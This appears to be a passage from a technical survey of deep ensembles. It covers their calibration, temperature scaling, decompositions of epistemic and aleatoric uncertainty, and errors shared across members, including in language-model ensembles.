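The members of a deep ensemble receive the same input and train on the same data, so their errors are far from independent. If both members in the example used the same signal, 80% would be correct without any correction. The members' probabilities alone do not determine the size of the correction, so it has to be fitted on held-out data.

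### Why calibrated members leave an ensemble underconfident

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, connected the problem to accuracy. They start from a weak form of calibration, in which average confidence over the whole test set equals accuracy. Their argument has three steps:

1. The ensemble's average confidence is no higher than the average confidence of its members.
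2. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy.
3. If the ensemble is calibrated too, its accuracy equals its own average confidence, so it is no more accurate than its members are on average.

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, and when they are, the members and the ensemble cannot both be calibrated. If the members are calibrated, the ensemble's average confidence is too low by at least the difference in accuracy. For example, if the members are right 76% of the time and the ensemble is right 81% of the time, the ensemble's average confidence is at most 76%, which is at least five points too low.

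Wu and Gales caution that this does not settle the question for calibration at each confidence level, because the members and the ensemble generally reach a given confidence on different inputs. But a model that is calibrated at every level is also calibrated overall, so an ensemble that improves on its members' accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated if they are. The argument depends on considering only the top class. If calibration instead only requires the average probability of each class to match its frequency, averaging preserves it. That property is very weak, however, because a model that predicts the base rates for every input also has it.

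Wu and Gales confirmed the prediction on CIFAR-100 with three architectures. After they scaled each member using its own best temperature, the ensemble was underconfident in every case.

### Mixup and label smoothing

Some common training methods make individual networks less confident, and ensembling then lowers confidence a second time. One of these methods is mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels:

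$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog has a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", so the network learns to make less extreme predictions. Label smoothing has a similar effect.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested mixup with three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that it raised accuracy but made calibration worse for all three. The ensembles were a deep ensemble of four 28-layer networks, an average of 20 predictions from one network with dropout switched on, and BatchEnsemble, with four members that shared most of their weights. The table gives the results for two of them.

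| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Deep ensemble, mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Deep ensemble, adjusted mixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | 96.2% | 1.8% | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| BatchEnsemble, mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 83.1% | 9.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, adjusted mixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 83.0% | 2.3% |

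Wen and colleagues found that label smoothing also worsened the calibration of all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, especially when it moved 20% or more of the target probability away from the true class. The evidence from ImageNet is much weaker because they tested only BatchEnsemble, and mixup raised its ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

The adjusted version of mixup in the table is their correction, CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, CAMixup compares accuracy with average confidence for each class on held-out images, then applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. During 250 passes on CIFAR-10, it used mixup more than 80% of the time for cats and dogs, but less than 10% of the time for cars and ships, which are easier to recognise.

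CAMixup worked for BatchEnsemble, giving it a lower ECE than it had without mixup. It only partly worked for deep ensembles, and Wen and colleagues leave open why. One possible reason is that CAMixup aims to make each network's confidence match its accuracy, but an ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident, as Wu and Gales argue.

Wen and colleagues blame the softened labels and recommend AugMix, a method that distorts images but keeps their labels intact. Their results for deep ensembles only partly support this. AugMix lowered ECE from 0.8% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100, so keeping the labels intact does not guarantee good calibration.

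### Averaging first, then calibrating

Temperature scaling can correct an underconfident ensemble, but only if the temperature suits the averaged prediction. Rahaman and Thiery compared four procedures:

- Average the members and do nothing else.
- Fit a separate temperature for each member, then average.
- Scale all members by one shared temperature, chosen to minimise the log loss of their average.
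- Average the members, then fit one temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery call this "pool-then-calibrate".

They concentrated on small training sets, where calibration is usually worse and training many networks is practical. They trained ensembles of 30 networks with mixup and set aside a few labeled examples to fit the temperature, such as 50 of the 1,000 available from CIFAR-10.

| ECE | Single network | Plain average | Pool-then-calibrate |
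|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 images | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), 1,000 images | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| Handwritten digits, 500 images | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

Plain averaging raised ECE on all five datasets, although it raised accuracy and lowered log loss. Fitting a temperature afterwards cut the ensemble's ECE by more than half on four datasets and by about 40% on the retinal photographs. The best temperature was below 1 in every experiment, so the correction always made the ensemble more confident. Fifty examples are very few for fitting a temperature, and on CIFAR-10 the ECE of 4.9% had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across different choices of those examples. Fitting the temperature on the training data did not work at all.

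Adding members worsened the calibration of the plain average. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.440 and 0.432. Pool-then-calibrate kept ECE near 3% at every ensemble size and improved the Brier score of fifteen networks further, to 0.406.

Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on all the CIFAR-100 training images, without mixup.

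| CIFAR-100, full training set | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

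These single networks were overconfident, so averaging them lowered ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. Calibrating each network before averaging instead raised the ensemble's ECE to 13.2%. The ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate than its members, so Wu and Gales's argument predicts a calibration error of about 7.6 points or more.

The results of Wu and Gales are compatible with this, although they found little difference between scaling the members before averaging and scaling the average. With wide 28-layer networks on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 1.9% with the first method and 1.8% with the second, and the difference was also small for two other large architectures. But the ensemble of wide networks was 3.4 points more accurate than a single one. If the scaled members had been calibrated, the ensemble's ECE would have been at least 3.4%, so the temperatures must have left the members somewhat overconfident.

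Rahaman and Thiery saw the same thing with their shared temperature, which made the members slightly overconfident and their average nearly calibrated. This method performed about as well as pool-then-calibrate. Scaling the members first therefore does no harm if the temperature is chosen to suit their average. Pool-then-calibrate is simpler because it needs only the averaged predictions.

### Comparing methods at their best temperature

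Temperature scaling takes little compute, so an improvement it could have achieved alone is a poor reason to train five networks. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that log loss should be compared only after each method has been set to its best temperature. At the default temperature of 1, a method can look better only because its confidence is closer to the right level.

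On ImageNet, the choice of temperature determined whether test-time augmentation improved the log loss of a deep ensemble of 50-layer networks. Test-time augmentation averages a model's predictions over several randomly altered copies of the input, such as different crops of a photograph. Adding it to the ensemble made log loss worse at the default temperature, but better when each method used its own best temperature. The extra averaging probably improved the predictions but also lowered confidence further, which outweighed the improvement at the default temperature.

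Ashukha and colleagues fit the temperature on test data to avoid using training data for it. They split the test set into random halves, fit the temperature on one half, measure log loss on the other, and then swap the halves. They repeat this with five different splits and average the results.

Some researchers advise against ranking models by expected calibration error (ECE), even after temperature scaling, because ECE estimates from a finite test set are biased and the bias can differ between models. A more elaborate measure, which uses bins of equal size and includes all classes, gave rankings of ensemble methods that changed with the number of bins and with which small probabilities it ignored.

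In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, an ensemble's log loss was 0.39 lower than a single network's without scaling and 0.30 lower in a fair comparison, with both scaled, so about three quarters of the advantage remained. For the Brier score, about nine tenths remained. The advantage in ECE disappeared, since the scaled single network had 2.1% and the scaled ensemble 3.4%. The ensemble still made better predictions in this experiment, but a single network could be calibrated just as well with much less computation. These shares come from one dataset and one type of network, and will differ elsewhere.

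In more recent benchmarks, deep ensembles still have substantial calibration errors, even where they are better calibrated than the alternatives. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring uncertainty, reports ECEs of 3.8% and 8.0% for deep ensembles on two tasks, compared with 9.3% and 10.6% for Packed-Ensembles, a design that needs about a quarter of the computation. On a third task, a deep ensemble had an ECE of 14.6%, compared with 20.8% for a single network. Because ECE has no sign, these figures do not show whether the ensembles were overconfident or underconfident.

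### Correcting disagreement separately

A single temperature makes all of an ensemble's predictions more confident or all of them less confident. That is a problem if the ensemble is too cautious where its members agree and too confident where they disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, propose fitting two numbers instead. If $f_m(x)$ stands for the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ for their average, the prediction is

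$$p(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x)+c_2\,\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)}{c_1}\right)$$

The first number, $c_1$, is a temperature that applies to every member. The second, $c_2$, scales the differences between the members. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary ensemble. Fixing $c_2$ at 1 and varying $c_1$ gives the shared temperature that Rahaman and Thiery tested, and setting $c_2$ to 0 averages the logits. The program tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

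Suppose two ensemble members answer a yes/no question, and each member's output can be written as one logit, the logarithm of the odds of "yes". On one input both logits are 2, and on another they are 4 and 0.

| Ensemble's probability of "yes" | Logits 2 and 2 | Logits 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| $c_1=1$, $c_2=2$ | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| $c_1=0.8$, $c_2=2$ | 0.92 | 0.54 |

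Doubling the differences among the members lowers confidence only on the input where they disagree. A slightly lower temperature then raises confidence on the other input. No single temperature applied to the averaged prediction could move the two probabilities in opposite directions.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on six text classification tasks, using both the full training set and a tenth of it for each task. Their ensembles combined fine-tuned language models of several architectures, with 17 million to 770 million parameters, so they were not deep ensembles in the strict sense. A greedy procedure built each ensemble by repeatedly adding the model that most improved log loss on validation data, until the ensemble had 5 or 50 members.

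With 50 members, JUCAL had a lower average log loss on all twelve versions of the tasks than any ensemble without it, including those calibrated with pool-then-calibrate. Heiss and colleagues report reductions of up to 15%. They also measured how many classes a prediction must list to include the true one at a chosen rate, usually 99%, and JUCAL reduced that number by up to 20%. On most of the tasks, five members with JUCAL did better than fifty with pool-then-calibrate and needed about a tenth of the computation to make predictions. The study also includes smaller tests on image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

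These results are promising, but Heiss and colleagues describe the paper as a preliminary version of an ongoing project, and the language models they used are small and old by 2026 standards. The six measures in their main comparison do not include ECE, so the evidence concerns the overall quality of the probabilities more than calibration itself. They also used fairly large sets of held-out data. Rahaman and Thiery found that even one temperature was unstable when fitted to 50 examples, so two numbers may be harder to fit when labeled data are scarce.

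## Epistemic uncertainty: what disagreement between members measures

A prediction of 50% can have two causes. If the input does not determine the answer, as with a coin toss, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the input does determine the answer but the model has learned too little to find it, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by how much ensemble members disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the members share, and it provides less information beyond the members' own uncertainty than early work suggested.

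The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters because they have different remedies. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more training examples, whereas high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to collect more information about each example. If a disease does not show up on X-rays, a thousand more X-rays will not help, but a blood test might. Adding the blood test to the inputs also means that a model could learn to predict some of what previously looked random. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore describe the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

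### The entropy decomposition

The usual measure of uncertainty in a predicted distribution $p$ is its entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693. Entropy is also the log loss a forecaster should expect if the probabilities in $p$ are correct.

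For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

This follows from replacing the $\bar p_k$ outside the logarithm in $H(\bar p)$ with the mean of the members' probabilities and writing $\log\bar p_k$ as $\log p_{m,k}-\log(p_{m,k}/\bar p_k)$. The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, and the last term, which is zero only if all members make the same prediction, represents the epistemic part. This last term is called the mutual information, and it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Fort and colleagues used to compare networks.

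Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, explain the split in terms of log loss. Suppose one member, chosen at random, has the true probabilities. A forecaster who doesn't know which one does best by predicting the average, with an expected log loss of $H(\bar p)$. If the forecaster knew which member was right, the expected log loss would be the mean member entropy. The mutual information is the difference, which is how much knowing the right member would reduce the expected loss. This interpretation assumes that one of the members is right.

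### Three pairs of predictions

Suppose an ensemble of two members answers a yes/no question.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99% and 99%, but the answer is "no" | 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When both members give 50%, the decomposition classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric. That is correct for a coin toss, but two networks that had learned nothing about the question could also both give 50%. The mean member entropy can therefore include epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty.

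When one member predicts 99% and the other 1%, disagreement makes up 92% of the total uncertainty. Both predictions are nearly certain and at least one is badly wrong, so more data might resolve the disagreement. The average prediction is 50%, the same as for the coin toss, so telling the two cases apart requires keeping the members' individual predictions.

When both members give 99% to the wrong answer, the total uncertainty is only 0.056 and the mutual information is zero, even though the log loss is 4.6. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, gives the same warning that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. Disagreement is measured without comparing a new input to the training inputs, so it can flag an unfamiliar input only if the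 members happen to respond to it differently.

### Other measures of disagreement

Each scoring rule has its own version of the decomposition. For the Brier score, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ replaces entropy, and the disagreement term is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For plain classification error, the total uncertainty is one minus the ensemble's confidence, and disagreement is the average gap between a member's highest probability and the probability it assigns to the ensemble's predicted class.

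These measures can rank the same predictions differently:

| Disagreement | Members at 60% and 40% | Members at 99% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Variance | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Classification-error version | 0.100 | 0 |

Two members that give "yes" probabilities of 60% and 40% favour opposite answers, yet their mutual information is about a third of that for two members at 99% and 80%, which both favour "yes". For small disagreements on a yes/no question, mutual information is roughly $V/(2\bar p(1-\bar p))$, where $\bar p$ is the members' mean probability of "yes" and $V$ is its variance across members. The same variance therefore gives higher mutual information when $\bar p$ is near 0 or 1. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a related criticism, that mutual information stays low when members make vague but different predictions. One alternative measure compares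 every pair of members and responds more strongly to such differences, but it has no upper limit, and a single probability close to zero can dominate it.

The choice between mutual information and variance often makes little difference in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares mutual information with the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. For ensembles and Bayesian networks, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.86 to 0.98, so the two measures ranked at least 93% of pairs of test samples in the same order.

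### The Bayesian interpretation

Bayesian statistics offers a reason to treat disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights $w$ and updates it with the training data $D$ to obtain a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit both the prior and the data. The prediction averages over all possible weights:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

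Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. But if an ensemble's members were random samples from the posterior, their average would estimate the integral, and their disagreement would estimate how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method, but Andrew Gordon Wilson, Pavel Izmailov and others argued in 2020 that these ensembles approximate this Bayesian average. Each premise of that argument is open to objection. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) works out the assumptions the argument requires for regression.

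Many training programs add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss to keep the weights small. Minimising that loss is the same as maximising the posterior under a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. But practitioners usually choose $\lambda$ to get good test results rather than to describe their beliefs about the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the choice of prior affects the posterior and remains under-examined.

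Each trained network in a deep ensemble is a plausible model, but training finds a local peak of the posterior rather than drawing a random sample from it. Random samples fall in a region in proportion to its total probability, which depends on the region's width as well as the height of its peak. Training is not guaranteed to reach regions in those proportions, and a deep ensemble doesn't correct for this because it gives every member the same weight.

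An ensemble represents the whole posterior by a few points, which Hoffmann and Elster call a crude approximation because it ignores the width of the posterior around each peak and can therefore greatly understate epistemic uncertainty. They replace each point with a normal distribution over the weights of the last layer, which they can calculate after ordinary training. This increases the epistemic uncertainty, and their numerical examples suggest that the result can be more reliable. In defence of ensembles, they note that many other Bayesian methods explore the area around one peak in detail but miss the other peaks. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that independent networks disagree more than networks sampled around one solution.

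The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so the spread among them can't be attributed to limited data alone. An exact Bayesian posterior also narrows as data accumulate, but calculating it involves no training seed.

Jain and Bates tried to measure how much of the epistemic uncertainty comes from the training data and how much from the random seeds. They made many versions of a training set by randomly weighting the examples, and trained a separate deep ensemble on each. Disagreement between the averages of these ensembles measures the effect of the data, and disagreement within each ensemble measures the effect of the seeds. Across several classification tasks, they report that the seeds accounted for most of the total, and that an ordinary deep ensemble captured this part. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

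This conclusion relies on a theorem that the total from the reweighted datasets approaches the Bayesian value as the training set grows. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth and that enough data would identify a unique set of weights. Neural networks violate the second assumption because reordering their hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Without the theorem, the large share due to seeds could mean that the total mostly measures randomness in training, so the experiment does not show whether disagreement reflects a lack of data.

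The most direct way to check an approximate posterior is to compare it with a carefully computed reference. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study that computed one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that requires a great deal of computation, and confirmed that faster approximations often differ substantially from the reference. The Bayesian view helps explain why averaging several different solutions makes sense, but it does not justify treating the members' spread as the width of a posterior.

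### Disagreement on shifted images

If disagreement measures a lack of relevant data, it should be higher on inputs that differ from the training set. This should hold even when the members are individually no more uncertain than usual, because if they were more uncertain, their own uncertainty would already flag those inputs. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members.

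The shifted test images came from several sources. Some were new photographs that other researchers had collected by the same procedure as the original datasets. Others showed the ten CIFAR-10 classes but came from ImageNet, and a further group had artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. For each image, the researchers used the Brier version of the decomposition:

$$U(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)+\text{variance},\qquad U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

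The ensembles tended to disagree more on the shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared. In the main text's examples, the expected variance at a given level of member uncertainty was only about 1% higher on the shifted images. Measuring disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the same pattern.

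A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on easy images and 0.08 on hard ones, whether or not the images are shifted. If 20% of the ordinary images are hard, their average variance is 0.024. If 50% of the shifted images are hard, their average variance is 0.045. Disagreement nearly doubles, but only because each member is itself uncertain about more of the images.

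The main text describes the remaining differences as small or statistically insignificant in every case, but the appendix shows a few sizeable ones, including one with a 169-layer network under the heaviest random noise. These exceptions followed no consistent pattern across networks or types of corruption, so they would be hard to use in practice.

For contrast, Abe and colleagues ran an exact Bayesian calculation with a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution over functions. They gave it 25 training points between 0 and 5 and computed predictions from −5 to 5. The posterior variance was much higher outside the training range than inside it, even where the noise was the same. Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but the deep ensembles did not show this pattern. Abe and colleagues conclude that members should not be treated as true posterior samples, though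 they do not reject the Bayesian interpretation altogether.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that disagreement contains a separate signal of unfamiliarity, at least for these kinds of shift. It does not refute several weaker claims:

- Disagreement does rise on shifted images, so it can still serve as a warning.
- At the same level of member uncertainty, some images still produce more disagreement than others. The experiment compared ordinary with shifted images, not correct with incorrect predictions, so it did not test whether this variation helps identify errors.
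- All the shifted images belonged to classes that the networks had learned. Inputs from entirely new classes might behave differently. Fort and colleagues did find high disagreement when they gave CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, but they did not hold the members' own uncertainty fixed.

### Comparison with a Gaussian process

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) studied what an ensemble's variance measures. They used random-feature regressors, a model simple enough for proofs, in which the features stay fixed during training. Each regressor was overparameterised, meaning that it had more features than training points and could fit the training data exactly.

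The average of infinitely many such regressors provably makes the same predictions as a single regressor with infinitely many features. The variance of the members' predictions at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely large model. It measures how much the prediction would change with a larger model, rather than with more data.

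A Gaussian process provides a standard of comparison. Its main ingredient is a kernel $k(x,x')$, which describes how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. For $N$ training inputs without noise, its posterior variance at a new input $x$ is

$$r^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}k_N(x)$$

Here $k_N(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ contains those between pairs of training inputs. The subtracted term is how much observing the function at the training inputs reduces the variance at $x$. The remaining variance is therefore zero at a training input and usually grows with distance from the data.

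The ensemble variance matches this quantity, up to a constant factor, under a strong assumption. After a linear transformation that removes correlations among the features' values at the training and test inputs, these values must be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The variance of the members, each with $D$ features, is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

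where $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ measures how complex the infinitely large model's fitted function is. The fraction is the same for every input, so disagreement ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does. Its size still means something different. With 6 training points, going from 200 to 400 features roughly halves the ensemble variance, although the amount of data is unchanged and the Gaussian process's variance stays the same.

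Common neural network features, such as $\max(0,\omega^\top x)$ with a random vector $\omega$, violate the independence assumption. If the input has only a few dimensions, the feature's values at enough training points determine $\omega$, and hence the feature's value at the new input. The values may be uncorrelated after the transformation, but they are not independent. The ensemble variance then depends on $x$ through more than $r^2(x)$, so no constant factor makes the two match.

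Dern and colleagues plotted both quantities for regressors with 200 features of this type and 6 training points, and found that the curves differed substantially across the range of inputs. They found similar differences with another type of feature and with two-dimensional inputs.

Dern and colleagues conclude that, with realistic features, ensemble variance does not correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty. Their proof supports this for random-feature regressors. Deep networks also learn their features, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that ensembles of the two kinds of model behave very differently, so the theorem gives reason to doubt the variance of deep ensembles but doesn't prove the same conclusion for them. The conclusion is consistent with experiments by Abe and colleagues, who found that images with high disagreement also tended to be those on which a larger network improved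 most.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement can be useful without faithfully measuring epistemic uncertainty, for example if it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tests this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. Average mutual information, a measure of disagreement, was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images as on the familiar ones for a deep ensemble, and 3.4 times as high for the less resource-intensive ensemble that the paper proposes.

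A ratio of averages does not show how often the uncertainty score would confuse individual familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports both measures for an ensemble of five networks on hospital data, with intensive-care patients as the familiar group and newborns as the unfamiliar one.

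| Score, all from the same ensemble | AUROC | Average for newborns ÷ average for familiar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (highest average probability) | 0.701 | 1.68 |
| Mutual information | 0.752 | 2.32 |
| Variance | 0.750 | 2.72 |

Variance had the higher ratio but did not separate the groups better than mutual information. Both did better than confidence, but an AUROC of 0.75 still means a familiar patient scores higher than a newborn in about a quarter of pairs. The results come from one trained ensemble, so it is unclear how much they would vary between training runs.

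These results show that disagreement is more informative than the same ensemble's confidence, but they do not show that five networks detect unfamiliar inputs better than one. A fair test of that needs a single-network baseline, and the standard one is the network's highest predicted probability. In their survey of published benchmarks, Gillis and Trappenberg place deep ensembles clearly above this baseline. But they give the same top rating to several single-network methods that check how close an input's internal features are to those of the training data, a comparison that disagreement does not make.

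The survey's ratings have only a few levels and combine studies with different networks and datasets, so they cannot show how much better ensembles are than a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg also recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of compute, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from training several times as many networks.

### Deciding when to abstain

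Uncertainty can also determine when a system withholds a prediction and passes the case to a person. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a five-member ensemble that withholds automatic triage when the members' mutual information is high. The members' probabilities are calibrated before they are compared. The paper calls mutual information a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and does not claim to separate it completely from aleatoric uncertainty.

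Mutual information is not always the right score for deciding when to abstain. To test a rule for abstaining, researchers remove test cases step by step, most uncertain first, and measure the average loss on the rest. Hofman and colleagues proved that the best order is by expected loss, which an ensemble estimates by its total uncertainty, calculated with the same scoring rule as the loss. For accuracy, this uncertainty is one minus the ensemble's confidence. Their experiments confirmed that matching the uncertainty measure to the loss works best.

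In the yes/no examples, where the members give 50% and 50%, or 99% and 1%, the average is 50% both times. This implies an error rate of one half, so the ensemble should abstain in both cases. A rule based on total uncertainty would do so, but a rule based on mutual information would abstain only in the second case, where the members disagree. However, total uncertainty is only as reliable as the ensemble's probabilities. If both members give 99% to the wrong answer, neither rule abstains.

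Disagreement is more useful for choosing which new examples to label (active learning). More labels won't help a model predict a fair coin toss, so the aim is to find examples whose answers it could learn. In experiments by Hofman and colleagues, the classification-error version of disagreement, which is high when members confidently favour different classes, worked best for this task. Mutual information worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble therefore needs different uncertainty scores for different decisions, but it can compute all the scores from the same member predictions.

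## Errors that all members share

When all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, neither averaging their predictions nor measuring their disagreement can reveal it. Recent measurements on language models suggest that most of the error a better model could avoid is shared in this way.

### Why agreement can hide an error

Suppose three members predict that a house will sell for \$290,000, \$300,000 and \$310,000. Their average is exactly right if the house sells for \$300,000 and \$100,000 too low if it sells for \$400,000, but the members disagree by the same amount in both cases.

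More generally, each member's prediction for an input with true answer $y$ can be written as

$$f_m=y+s+e_m$$

where $s$ is the error that all members share and $e_m$ is the member's own error. Averaging shrinks only the $e_m$. Disagreement also depends only on them, because adding the same number to every prediction does not change the differences between them. Detecting $s$ requires the true answer or some other outside evidence.

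Training data is one of several sources of shared errors. If a court changes the law after the newest document in the training set was written, every model trained on that set will tend to state the old rule.

The architecture can also limit all members equally. A language model that reads only the last 512 characters cannot use a name that appeared two pages earlier, whatever its random seed.

The training objective can bias every member's predictions in the same direction. Networks that minimise absolute error learn to predict the median. When the target is house prices, a few very expensive houses can pull the mean above the median, so all such networks would underestimate the mean.

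Finally, the members may all be too simple to represent the true relation. Suppose that relation is $y=x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the lowest squared error is $x-\frac{1}{6}$, which gives 0.33 at $x=0.5$ instead of 0.25. With enough data, every straight-line model converges to this line, so an ensemble of them would make nearly identical predictions and still be wrong.

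### Splitting a language model's loss

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated how much of the error is shared. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ is the model's prediction, the expected log loss is

$$L(q)=E+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

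The first term, $E$, is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model would incur it, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat the reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty. The two are equal if the model is calibrated. When they recalibrated 45 public models, each model's log loss fell by less than 0.34%. This suggests assuming calibration is reasonable, although their corrections may have missed some miscalibration.

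For an ensemble, let $\bar L$ be the mean loss of the members and $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction. The members' reducible loss then splits into two parts:

$$\bar L-E=(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})+(L_{\text{ens}}-E)$$

Combining the members recovers the first part, which the paper calls the spread, but leaves the second. Disagreement among the members does not reveal the second part, so the entropy decomposition does not count it as epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble averages logits, so the spread does not depend on which token actually follows.

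Eight models from the Pythia family, each with 405 million parameters, had a mean loss of 0.588 nats per byte of text (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Their ensemble's loss was 0.562, and the difference of 0.026 is the spread. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, the members' reducible loss was 0.254. The ensemble removed about 10% of that, and the spread does not reveal the remaining 0.228. The paper also multiplies the spread by $M/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of members, to estimate what an unlimited number of members would remove, which raises the share to 11.7%.

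Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly interpret the unseen part as the limited capacity of the model family. As their appendix notes, it also includes shared limitations of the data and training, so its size alone does not show that a larger model would fix it.

### How the two parts shrink with model size

The study fitted a power law to each part. The spread falls as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the unseen loss as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in one member. A larger exponent means a faster fall.

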